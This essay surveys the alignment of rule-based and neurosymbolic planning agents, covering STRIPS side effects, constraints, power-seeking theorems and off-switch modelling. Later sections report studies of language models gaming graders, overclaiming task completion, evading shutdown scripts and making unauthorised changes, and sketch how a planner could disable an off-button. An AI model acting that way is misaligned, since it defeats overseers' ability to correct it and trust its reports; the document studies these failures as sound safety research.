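# Alignment of rule-based and neurosymbolic goal-seeking agents

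## What rule-based and hybrid agents are

A rule-based agent is a program that pursues a goal using knowledge that people can write and read, such as if-then rules, stored facts, and descriptions of what each action does. Its knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and a logic engine draws conclusions from them. Many such agents also have a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to one that meets the goal. Researchers call this style of AI symbolic, in contrast to neural networks, which learn numerical weights from data. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, agent combines neural networks with symbolic parts.

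Symbolic systems led the field for decades until neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). They have since returned as components of hybrid systems, reviving an old disagreement about whether writing out an agent's goal and rules explicitly makes it safer or just makes it fail in different ways. The answer depends a good deal on how the agent works.

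### How rules fire and chain

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives advice in one field by applying rules taken from human specialists. A group at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the system, gives the general form of its rules: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true. A rule fires when the engine finds all its conditions among the known facts. Firing adds the conclusion to those facts, where it may satisfy a condition of another rule, a process called chaining.

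Take two rules about computer files:

- Rule 1: if nobody has opened file f for a year, then f is dormant.
- Rule 2: if f is dormant and f is large, then f is a candidate for the archive.

Suppose nobody has opened the file `paper` for a year and `paper` is large. Forward chaining starts from these facts. Rule 1 fires and adds "`paper` is dormant". Both conditions of Rule 2 now hold, so it fires and adds "`paper` is a candidate for the archive". The engine stops when no rule adds anything new.

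Backward chaining starts with the question of whether `paper` is a candidate for the archive. The engine looks for a rule with that conclusion, finds Rule 2, and turns its two conditions into subgoals. "Large" is already a fact, but "dormant" has to be derived from Rule 1, so the next subgoal is to find out whether anyone has opened the file in the past year. The University of Texas course page *Rule-Based Expert Systems* gives this procedure as a short recursive function. The function returns true if the goal is in the database. Otherwise, if some rule concludes the goal, it tries to prove each of that rule's conditions. If no rule does, it asks the user.

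Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusion here, but a forward chainer derives everything the facts support, whether or not it is needed, while a backward chainer looks only at what bears on the question being asked. MYCIN worked mostly backwards, and during consultations it asked the user for the data it lacked.

MYCIN's designers kept the rules separate from the engine so that they could change a medical rule without changing the inference procedure. They had first considered a semantic network (a web of linked concepts) but dropped it, partly because the physicians on the project found rules easier to follow and could criticise the line of reasoning that chained rules gave them. But the engine has no test for whether a rule is true, so it would chain an omen as readily as a rule about bacteria. The same chapter cites Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that contain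 large sets of if-then omens. In one of them, if a man accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it, he will defeat his adversary.

### Planning problems in the STRIPS form

Rules like these yield conclusions, but to produce actions a program also needs a domain model, which describes the possible states and what each action requires and changes. The standard form goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which presents a problem solver for a robot that moves about and rearranges objects. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that boxes stay put when the robot moves. The need for such axioms is one version of the frame problem. STRIPS avoids it by listing only what an action changes and treating everything else as unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with a robot that pushes an object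 through a door. The action's delete list contains the facts that the robot and the object are in the first room, and its add list contains the facts that they are in the second. The fact that the door connects the rooms is on neither list, so it persists.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), give the modern definition. A STRIPS planning problem is a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

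- F is a finite set of fluents, statements that can be true in one state and false in another.
- I ⊆ F is the set of fluents true at the start.
- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a), all of them sets of fluents.
- G ⊆ F is the goal.

A state s is the set of fluents true in it, and every fluent not in the set counts as false. Performing action a in state s gives the new state

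δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if Pre(a) ⊆ s,

and is undefined otherwise. In words: check the preconditions, remove the delete list, put in the add list. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains every fluent in G. Nothing else enters the definition. Two sequences that both reach G are both plans, however different the states in which they end.

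The running example is a small domain from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which describes a hypothetical "softbot" (software robot) instructed to bring disk use below 90%. The setting was realistic even then. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a working softbot that operated a UNIX shell, with commands for mail, file transfer and file manipulation.

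To avoid arithmetic, suppose the disk holds one large file, `paper`. Disk use is above 90% while the file is there and below 90% once it is gone. The three fluents are `on_disk(paper)`, `on_tape(paper)` and `low_use`. The initial state is {`on_disk(paper)`} and the goal is {`low_use`}. The agent has three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `delete(f)` | `on_disk(f)` | `low_use` | `on_disk(f)` |
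| `archive(f)` | `on_disk(f)` | `on_tape(f)` | (empty) |
| `restore(f)` | `on_tape(f)` | `on_disk(f)` | `low_use` |

(The action `delete(f)` removes a file from the disk, whereas an action's delete list removes fluents from the state. The shared word is an accident.) Archiving copies the file to tape and leaves the original in place. One valid plan is `archive(paper)` followed by `delete(paper)`:

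```
s0 = {on_disk(paper)}
s1 = {on_disk(paper), on_tape(paper)}     after archive(paper)
s2 = {on_tape(paper), low_use}            after delete(paper)
```

The goal is a subset of s2, so the plan is valid. Performing `restore(paper)` afterwards would lead back to s1 and undo the goal. With several files, `low_use` would depend on the sum of their sizes, so the model would need numbers. Later planning languages, such as version 2.1 of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), support them.

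A plan that is valid in the model is guaranteed to work on the real disk only under the usual assumptions of classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni spell out: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else causes changes, and each action is indivisible with fully predictable effects. If a colleague saves a large video while the plan runs, the disk will still be full even though the plan is valid in the model.

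### Four ways of joining neural and symbolic parts

Neurosymbolic AI has no sharp boundaries. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) distinguishes integration, which builds formal reasoning into the network itself, from hybrid systems, in which a symbolic component and a network work side by side. On this account, a large language model (a network trained to generate text) qualifies when it is part of an agent that executes the code the model writes, but not merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols. For alignment, the most important details of a hybrid system are where the goal is represented and which component chooses the action.

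In one design, a neural network supplies a planner with facts about its surroundings. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes such a system on paper, without measured results, for a factory robot that fastens screws. A vision-language model turns camera images into facts with confidence values: object `screw_12` is a screw (0.93), and its thread size is M3 (0.70). The hole's thread size comes from the factory's design data and is treated as certain. An operator or the production software supplies the goal, `fastened(screw_12, hole_A)`. The planner confirms that the screw and hole are compatible, looks up a torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres, and returns five actions, from picking up the screw to verifying the torque. The goal is a formula outside the network, and the planner chooses the actions. The network only supplies starting facts, but the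 plan depends heavily on them, since the finding that the screw fits rests on a thread-size reading with confidence 0.70. Training can also produce labels that satisfy every rule but do not mean what their names suggest, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

In a second design, a language model writes a formal version of the problem and a solver solves it. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Logic-LM, in which the model translates a question into logic, a deterministic solver does the inference, and the solver's error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Program-Aided Language models do the same with Python code. For agents, the model often writes in a planning language, and *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points to extensive work of this kind. The solver receives only the formal version of the goal,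 not the user's sentence. It chooses the actions, but the language model determines much of what the solver can return by writing the goal and perhaps the domain model too.

The order can also be reversed, so that a network generates candidate proofs, plans or actions and a program called a checker tests whether they meet a formal specification. In the LLM-Modulo framework, which the same survey attributes to Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model produces candidate plans and external verifiers criticise them until one passes. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) applies the idea to robots, using a logic component that diagnoses the faults in a plan and returns it for repair. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists several more systems with this structure, including VeriPlan, which couples a language-model planner to a model checker. In these systems, the network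 chooses the actions and the checker can reject them. The goal is stated in the prompt and, to the extent that somebody formalised it, in the checker's specification. The checker does not test anything the specification leaves out. Mathematics is the easiest case, because the statement of a theorem is the entire goal.

The loosest way to combine rules with a language-model agent is to put a rule layer around it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails. The model picks a tool call, and ordinary code checks the call before it runs. Neural guardrails leave the checking to a second model, which makes a bad action less likely but cannot rule it out. Hong and colleagues mention a simulated airline agent that can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, because the rule against this was only in the prompt. A symbolic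 guardrail would block that call, but it contains only prohibitions, not a goal. The goal is still text in the prompt, and the model both interprets it and chooses the action.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes this kind of agent as a loop: observe the environment, retrieve relevant memory, generate a candidate action, validate it, execute it. Much depends on who controls the validation step. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, point out that in most language-model agents the specification is only context for a single model, which acts, evaluates the outcome and declares the task complete. On a benchmark called Skills-Bench, the rate at which agents claimed completion exceeded the rate at which they passed the official evaluation by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. A STRIPS planner cannot make that particular mistake inside its own model, because membership of G in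 the final state is a matter of comparing two sets. (It can of course be wrong about the world.)

Hybrids are no longer unusual. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic methods as already central to frontier models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers both in operation and as a source of training signal. But in December 2025, d'Avila Garcez wrote that the industry's leaders had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as mainstream. I think most of this disagreement comes from different definitions, since d'Avila Garcez has in mind a repeated cycle of extracting rules from a network and training them back in.

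### Alignment, specification gaming and side effects

An agent is aligned to the extent that its behavior matches what the people it acts for intend. When the goal is explicit, this involves two comparisons, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists separately as validation, which concerns the definition of the system's purpose, and verification, which concerns whether the system works as specified. The archive-then-delete plan passes verification because its final state includes `low_use`. Whether the user wanted `low_use` is a question of validation, which no computation on the domain model can answer. Marra and colleagues add that a formal guarantee covers the user's requirement only if the specification captures that requirement and the system's computations are consistent with the symbols' intended meanings.

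Specification gaming is meeting the stated goal or measure in a way its author did not intend. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) traces the idea to work by Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Krakovna and colleagues in 2020. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from automated program repair, where a patch can pass all the given tests without fixing the bug. The word "gaming" is misleading for a planner because it suggests cunning. A planner returns a sequence that satisfies G, whether or not the result is what its author intended.

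Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as any change to the state that results from the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Their formal definition for STRIPS compares the first state with the last. A fluent is a side effect if it was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in G. The loss of a fluent that was true at the start is also a side effect. In the example plan, `on_tape(paper)` becomes true and `on_disk(paper)` becomes false, so the plan has two side effects. Neither is bad, and no plan could reach the goal without the second. The definition does not distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones, even though the same three actions also allow a harmful plan.

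### Two opposed expectations

The hopeful view is that when goals and plans are explicit, people can read the goal before the agent acts, correct a wrong line, and have a program prove that a plan respects a limit. d'Avila Garcez expects formal reasoning and shared symbolic knowledge to address the unreliability of current AI, and offers them as an alternative to alignment through reinforcement learning. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Brandon Colelough argues that symbolic AI avoids the "black box" problem because humans can understand it, though it is disputed how understandable large or hybrid systems remain. Hong and colleagues' argument about guarantees seems stronger to me. A company whose agent could leak a patient database needs to know whether certain actions can be ruled out, which it can't learn from evidence about how the agent usually behaves.

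The pessimistic view is older than these systems. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener was writing mainly about machines that learn to play games, but the argument applies to any machine that has an incompletely stated purpose and that nobody can stop in time. Any planner whose goal omits something important meets the first condition.

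Legibility may even make matters worse. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of giving parts of a program names like GOAL or UNDERSTAND. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell quotes his warning that programmers who do this may mislead many people, most of all themselves. If the three fluents in the disk domain were renamed `p1`, `p2` and `p3` throughout, the planner would find exactly the same plans. The name `low_use` only informs the human reader, who may assume it includes many things that are not in the model, such as the computer still having everyone's work on it.

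Both views start from the fact that the goal is written down separately from the machinery that pursues it. They differ on whether a person who inspects the goal will notice what is missing. The hopeful view is that they will, and the pessimistic view is that a plausible name keeps them from noticing.

Language models can also pursue goals literally, so this behavior alone does not set symbolic agents apart. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which language models could score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. A risk specific to explicit goals would have to come from gaps in the domain model, symbols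 that no longer match the world, or the confidence people place in a formula because they can read it.

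## Writing a goal that a planner will not meet in a harmful way

The harmful plan in the disk domain is the single action `delete(paper)`. Performing it in the initial state leads to {`low_use`}, which contains the goal, so the plan is valid even though it destroys the only copy of the paper. Archiving the paper before deleting it takes two actions, so a planner that looks for short plans finds the harmful one first. Weld and Etzioni open with the same failure, in which the softbot reduces disk use by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without backing them up to tape.

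It takes no training or reward to produce this behavior. Classical planning, as *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) notes, assumes that a plan either satisfies the goal or does not, so a fluent that G omits has no weight at all. (A program that scores and rewrites its own rules, like Douglas Lenat's EURISKO in the early 1980s, can also game its own scoring, but an ordinary planner's goal and rules stay fixed.)

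Klassen and colleagues suspect that planning researchers overlooked the problem because they usually designed each domain by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols to represent side effects. A planner can't avoid breaking a vase if its model has no fluent for vases. The disk domain has the necessary symbols, but the goal doesn't use them. A designer can therefore either add a condition that no plan may violate or rank the valid plans by the damage they do.

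### Constraints that outrank the goal

Weld and Etzioni chose two restricted kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner can check while it builds a plan. They also considered giving the agent a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. The planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan.

The stronger kind is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of replacing the variables in C with particular objects,

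if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. So whatever C describes, if it holds at the start, has to hold after every step. For the disk domain, a suitable constraint is

`dont-disturb(on_tape(f) or on_disk(f))`.

Under this constraint, every file that has a copy somewhere at the start must still have one somewhere after each action. Deleting `paper` outright violates it. The planner can still archive `paper` and then delete it, because the file is in both places after the first action and on tape after the second.

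An agent under such a constraint must not cause new violations, but it need not repair old ones. If C states that all of a user's files are read-protected and one is already readable, the agent may leave that file as it is. These constraints can never contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies all of them. Rules of the form "keep C true" can contradict each other, and whether a set of them is consistent is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question in every case.

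To build a safe plan, the planner tests each action before adding it. For each effect of the action, a function called `violation` computes the condition under which that effect would make C false. If the effect is that `paper` is no longer on disk, the condition is that `paper` is not on tape. Unless the function reports that no conflict is possible, the planner has four options:

- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true in the initial state. The action can then go into the plan.
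- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition S. The planner adds "S is false" as a subgoal for the moment when the action runs.
- Evade it, by adding steps which ensure that the violation condition is false once the action has run.
- Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to the goal.

In the disk domain, the planner starts from `low_use` and considers `delete(paper)`. It can't disavow the threat, because `paper` is on disk at the start, and it can't confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It can evade the threat by using `archive(paper)` to get `paper` onto tape. The planner therefore plans to archive `paper` and then delete it, although nobody told it to archive anything. If the tape drive is broken, it can't evade the threat, and since no other action frees space, the agent refuses the request. Weld and Etzioni intended `dont-disturb` constraints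 to override direct orders in this way.

The weaker constraint, `restore(C)`, applies only to the final state Wₙ and gives way to the goal. A plan satisfies it if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The typical case for `restore` is an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them and compresses them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal, then adds a clean-up subgoal for each thing the plan disturbs, and drops any clean-up subgoal it cannot achieve. The order of priority is therefore `dont-disturb`, the user's goal, `restore`. This two-stage procedure is quick but can miss a plan that leaves everything as it was, because the first stage may choose an action with side effects when one without them was available, and the second stage may be unable to undo those effects.

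All this holds only within the planner's model, which must be complete. The method assumes that the planner has complete knowledge, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action description lists every fluent the action affects. If deleting a file also removed its entry from the tape catalogue, but the model omitted this effect, archive-then-delete would pass the test and the paper might still be lost. Weld and Etzioni also had no good way to handle resources that a task legitimately uses up. They suggested a constraint to consume as little as possible, but it may again force the planner to examine every plan.

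The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to think of C, the condition that a `dont-disturb` constraint protects. The constraint works even against plans that nobody foresaw, but only if somebody thought of the harm in advance.

### Counting changes and keeping later goals reachable

A planner that makes as few changes as possible would not need a list of harms, but it can still choose a harmful plan. Klassen and colleagues call a plan fluent-preserving if no other valid plan has fewer fluent side effects. In the disk domain, deleting the paper outright has one side effect, the loss of `on_disk(paper)`, while archiving it and then deleting it has two, so this rule selects the plan that destroys the paper.

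Weighting some fluents more heavily than others, an option Klassen and colleagues mention, doesn't help here, because archive-then-delete changes everything that outright deletion changes. Outright deletion, the harmful plan, therefore never scores worse than archive-then-delete, however large the penalties on individual changes.

Their main proposal is to measure what a plan does to the options of other agents. Let H be a finite set of pairs ⟨Ĝ, i⟩, where Ĝ is a goal that agent i could reach from the initial state and might want later. A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves i unable to reach Ĝ. The score of a plan π is

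score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i) · 𝟙[agent i cannot reach Ĝ from δ(I, π)],

where the sum runs over all pairs in H, w is a weight, and 𝟙[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights can be the probabilities that each goal comes up next, in which case the lowest-scoring plan is the one least likely to get in the next agent's way. They can also express how important it is to keep each goal open, whether or not anyone is likely to pursue it.

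Suppose H contains one pair, in which the user may want `on_disk(paper)` and can run `restore`. With a weight of 1, deleting the file outright scores 1 and archiving it first scores 0, so the planner archives it. The result depends on what the user can do. If only the agent can operate the tape drive, the user cannot get the file back under either plan, so both score 1 and the planner no longer prefers archiving.

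A stricter measure counts policy side effects. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a plan has a policy side effect if it leaves an agent that follows a particular policy unable to reach its goal. Both plans have this effect on a user who always opens the paper straight from the disk, since no valid plan leaves the paper there.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot truck that must reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. With all weights at 1, the direct route has a goal score of 3, because it cuts off all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells. A plan that uses this ability lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, so its goal score is 1, for the wood. Its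 policy score is 2, because the raccoon also has to take a different path from the one it had planned.

To compute such plans, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues translate the problem into one that an existing cost-minimising planner can solve. For fluent side effects, the translation adds an action `end`, which becomes available once the original goal holds. After `end`, the planner must process every fluent outside the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fluent has its original value and 1 if it has changed. A lowest-cost complete plan therefore has the fewest side effects. For goal side effects, the new problem includes a simulation in which the planner copies the state in which the truck finished, plans on behalf of the beaver from there, resets to the copy, and repeats this for the next pair in H. Each goal that the planner fails to reach adds that pair's weight to the cost. *Planning to Avoid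 Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that the lowest cost in the translated problem equals the lowest possible score in the original.

The experiments covered the wildlife domain and adapted versions of three standard planning domains. In the wildlife domain, planning for the fewest changes reduced the truck's unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but left all three animal goals blocked. In one problem about floor-painting robots, the plan with the fewest changes made 2 instead of 6 but blocked another robot's goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable, much as in the disk example. Goal-preserving planning reduced the number of blocked goals to 1 in the wildlife domain and to 0 in every other problem, although ordinary planning already blocked none in 7 of the 12. Goal-preserving planning was slower, taking between 14 and 97 seconds on these small problems, compared with about half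 a second for ordinary planning.

A goal score is only a preference, so a planner can still choose a harmful plan when no harmless one exists. The table shows what a planner that otherwise prefers short plans does in the disk domain under each rule, with and without a working tape drive.

| Rule added to the goal `low_use` | Tape drive works | Tape drive broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | deletes the only copy | deletes the only copy |
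| Fewest changed fluents | deletes the only copy | deletes the only copy |
| `restore(on_tape(f) or on_disk(f))` | archives, then deletes | deletes the only copy |
| Keep the user's later goal `on_disk(paper)` reachable | archives, then deletes | deletes the only copy |
| `dont-disturb(on_tape(f) or on_disk(f))` | archives, then deletes | refuses |

A designer can use both refusal and ranking. Refusal is clearly right when an irreplaceable file is at stake, but a ranking is more useful for a truck that would otherwise never deliver anything.

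The goal score also depends on foresight, because H was written by hand in the experiments, though it may be easier to guess what people will want to do next than to list everything that could go wrong. The score considers only single goals pursued immediately after the plan, not sequences of goals or other agents acting at the same time. Klassen and colleagues also warn that an agent protecting the goals in H may disrupt goals outside it. Finally, people may be able to reach a goal without knowing how. After archive-then-delete, the user can restore the paper, but will think it is lost if they don't know about the tape. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) treats such unintended changes to what people know or believe as a separate safety problem, and gives a way to avoid only some of them.

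### Domain models learned from data

In the disk domain, one person could write both the goal and the fluents. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), a position paper with no experiments, argues that this arrangement has kept goals and models well matched, and that learning the model from data will disrupt this. Someone who models a room by hand has to think about what a robot could knock over, but someone given a learned model may never do so. They may not know which fluents the model contains, or may misjudge what one covers, such as how small an object has to be to count as `small`. Untrained users may also expect the system to infer obvious requirements they left out, especially if they type an ordinary sentence and software translates it into a goal. That translation can also introduce errors.

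Two other papers formalise the mismatch between the user's model and the robot's. *Goal Alignment* (2023) represents the human's beliefs about the robot's actions and initial state separately, and points out that a plan can then achieve the stated goal without achieving the one the human had in mind. If `delete` moved files to a recycle bin, as a user might believe, `low_use` would leave out nothing important. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that, for some pairs of human and robot models, no objective that is sufficient in the human's model is correctly specified in the robot's. In those cases, rewording the goal cannot solve the problem. The user and the agent need a better shared picture of the actions, or the agent must be able to recognise that it cannot meet the user's expectations.

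Learned models also have an advantage, because a general-purpose model may contain thousands of fluents unrelated to the current task, and a planner can count or preserve those even if the user never mentioned them. This only works if the learning algorithm records effects that are irrelevant to the tasks it was built for, which Klassen and colleagues ask researchers to aim for. They also want safety benchmarks for planners, since the standard competition problems assume that every goal is complete.

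The planner's model will still omit some effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes such omissions as inevitable for agents outside the laboratory. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and spread them around the house as it continued its cleaning cycle. No score computed on the vacuum cleaner's model could have detected this effect, because the model did not include it.

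*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes that an agent learn about its negative side effects after deployment. In the paper's example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot learns a penalty from people's feedback and replans to reduce it, within a set limit on how much worse it may do its main task. Because the main task comes first, the paper confines the method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The robot's state description must also distinguish rug from floor. If it doesn't, a person can rearrange the room instead, which requires no change to the robot's model.

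They also describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that fits the disk example well. The agent treats every fluent it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If there is none, it asks the user which ones it may change. With `on_disk(paper)` locked, no plan reaches `low_use`, so the agent would have to ask before removing the paper from the disk, as the user would probably have wanted.

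### Resources and off-switches as subgoals

Planners turn the preconditions of useful actions into subgoals, and achieving some of those subgoals takes things from other people. Suppose the only tape is full because it holds the sole copy of a colleague's `report`. Archiving now requires a free tape, and the model includes an action that wipes the tape. If the user has protected only `paper`, the planner reasons backwards from `low_use` to deletion, from deletion to a backup, and from the backup to a free tape. It returns a plan that wipes the tape, archives `paper` and deletes it from the disk, even though nobody gave the agent a goal about tapes. The constraint with the variable f also covers `report`, so the planner has to secure another copy of the report or return no plan.

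*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a general version of this. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent can act in each region, and some actions need resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions, and it always picks a strategy with the highest total. Suppose the agent's utility does not depend on what happens in region i, and let u be the highest total it can get from the other regions without using anything from i. If extracting resources from i returns at least as many resources as it uses and allows a total above u, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from i.

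The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Let Δu be the most that the agent's utility can vary with the state of region i. If the extracted resources allow a total above u + Δu elsewhere, every optimal strategy still extracts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that very powerful agents with no stake in a region would not leave it alone, contrary to what some critics had suggested. They give short proofs and acknowledge that readers who already found the idea obvious will find the theorems trivial.

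Two features of symbolic planners limit how far this applies to them. First, a STRIPS planner stops at any state that contains G, so it does not pursue a second tape once one is free, whereas the agent in the theorems keeps collecting as long as another unit adds any utility. Second, a `dont-disturb` constraint forbids an action no matter how much utility would be gained elsewhere, so there is no Δu to exceed, as there is with a finite penalty.

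Classical planning assumes that the agent is the only source of change, so nobody else can press an off-button in the model, and no plan needs a step to prevent it. To represent shutdown, a modeller could add an operator who presses the button at noon. The press has a conditional effect that makes `running` false if `button_connected` is true. All the agent's actions require `running`, so the press threatens any steps left in the plan after noon. The planner can respond with confrontation, the same method that can keep files safe from a conditional effect. It adds "`button_connected` is false" as a subgoal, and if the model has an action that disconnects the button, it adds that action to the plan.

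A planner can resist a button press in this way only if four conditions hold: its model includes the press, its plan has steps left after the press, some action can block the press, and no constraint forbids that action. If the designer leaves the button out of the model, the planner can't plan against it, but it also can't predict that cutting power to a certain circuit would disable the button. A large learned model might include the button even if nobody chose to include it.

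Adding `dont-disturb(button_connected)` stops the planner from disconnecting the button, but if the model has an action for locking the operator out of the room, the planner can still use it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a correctable agent in 2015: it should tolerate being switched off, avoid manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. The constraint meets part of the first requirement. It doesn't make the agent reconnect a button that came loose by accident, because `dont-disturb` never requires repairs.

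Thorstad also sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows what such a constraint contributes. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it interfered with the button. An agent under the constraint violates this assumption because it rejects any plan to touch the button, whatever the outcome. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, though this does not prove that the agent is safe.

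Researchers dispute how much these arguments show about real systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue something useful for one of its goals, because it has other goals too. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value.

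Thorstad's objection has less force against planners than against almost anything else. People refrain from robbing banks because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. A planner has only G and its constraints, so it considers other things its users value only if somebody wrote them in. Thorstad concedes something close to this, granting that goals could go badly wrong if people had to formalise them and hard-code them as simple instructions. Present planners are harmless mostly because their models are small, and a planner can't plan to seize resources that its model has no fluents for.

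### Planners compared with reasoning models

Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. As evidence, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused, for the right reasons, when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster. But answering a question about a bad plan is different from avoiding one when a score is at stake, which is what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. In one of their settings, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and the grading script checks only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

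One study of language models found causes of gaming that have no counterpart in a planner. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier version. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems. Every model tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the high level, though the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. A deterministic planner has no rate of gaming, because it returns the same plan for the same problem every time. If that plan games the goal, the whole cause lies in the goal and the domain model, where someone can correct it for all later runs.

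The remedies are more alike. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave language models a way to decline impossible tasks, which resembles Weld and Etzioni's option to refuse. This brought gaming in the summary task below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%, but it worked less well in coding tasks. They also told models not to use the specific exploit, much as a `dont-disturb` constraint specifies what to leave alone. This reduced gaming for all models but one, but did not eliminate it. They add that in real use nobody would know all the exploits in advance. People who write `dont-disturb` constraints also can't foresee everything they should rule out, although a planner never breaks a constraint it has been given, within its model of the world.

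Shutdown experiments show a similar pattern. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of math problems and warned them that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In follow-up work by DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped evading shutdown once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the evasion therefore seems to have come from an unclear order of priorities, and Weld and Etzioni's scheme fixes that order in advance.

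Language-model agents also do damage by taking actions that the task does not need. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, each with a goal and a separate list of changes that the user had authorised. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. When the request was unambiguous, the figure was 4.1%. A shortest plan contains no superfluous actions, and the harm in the disk domain comes from doing too little.

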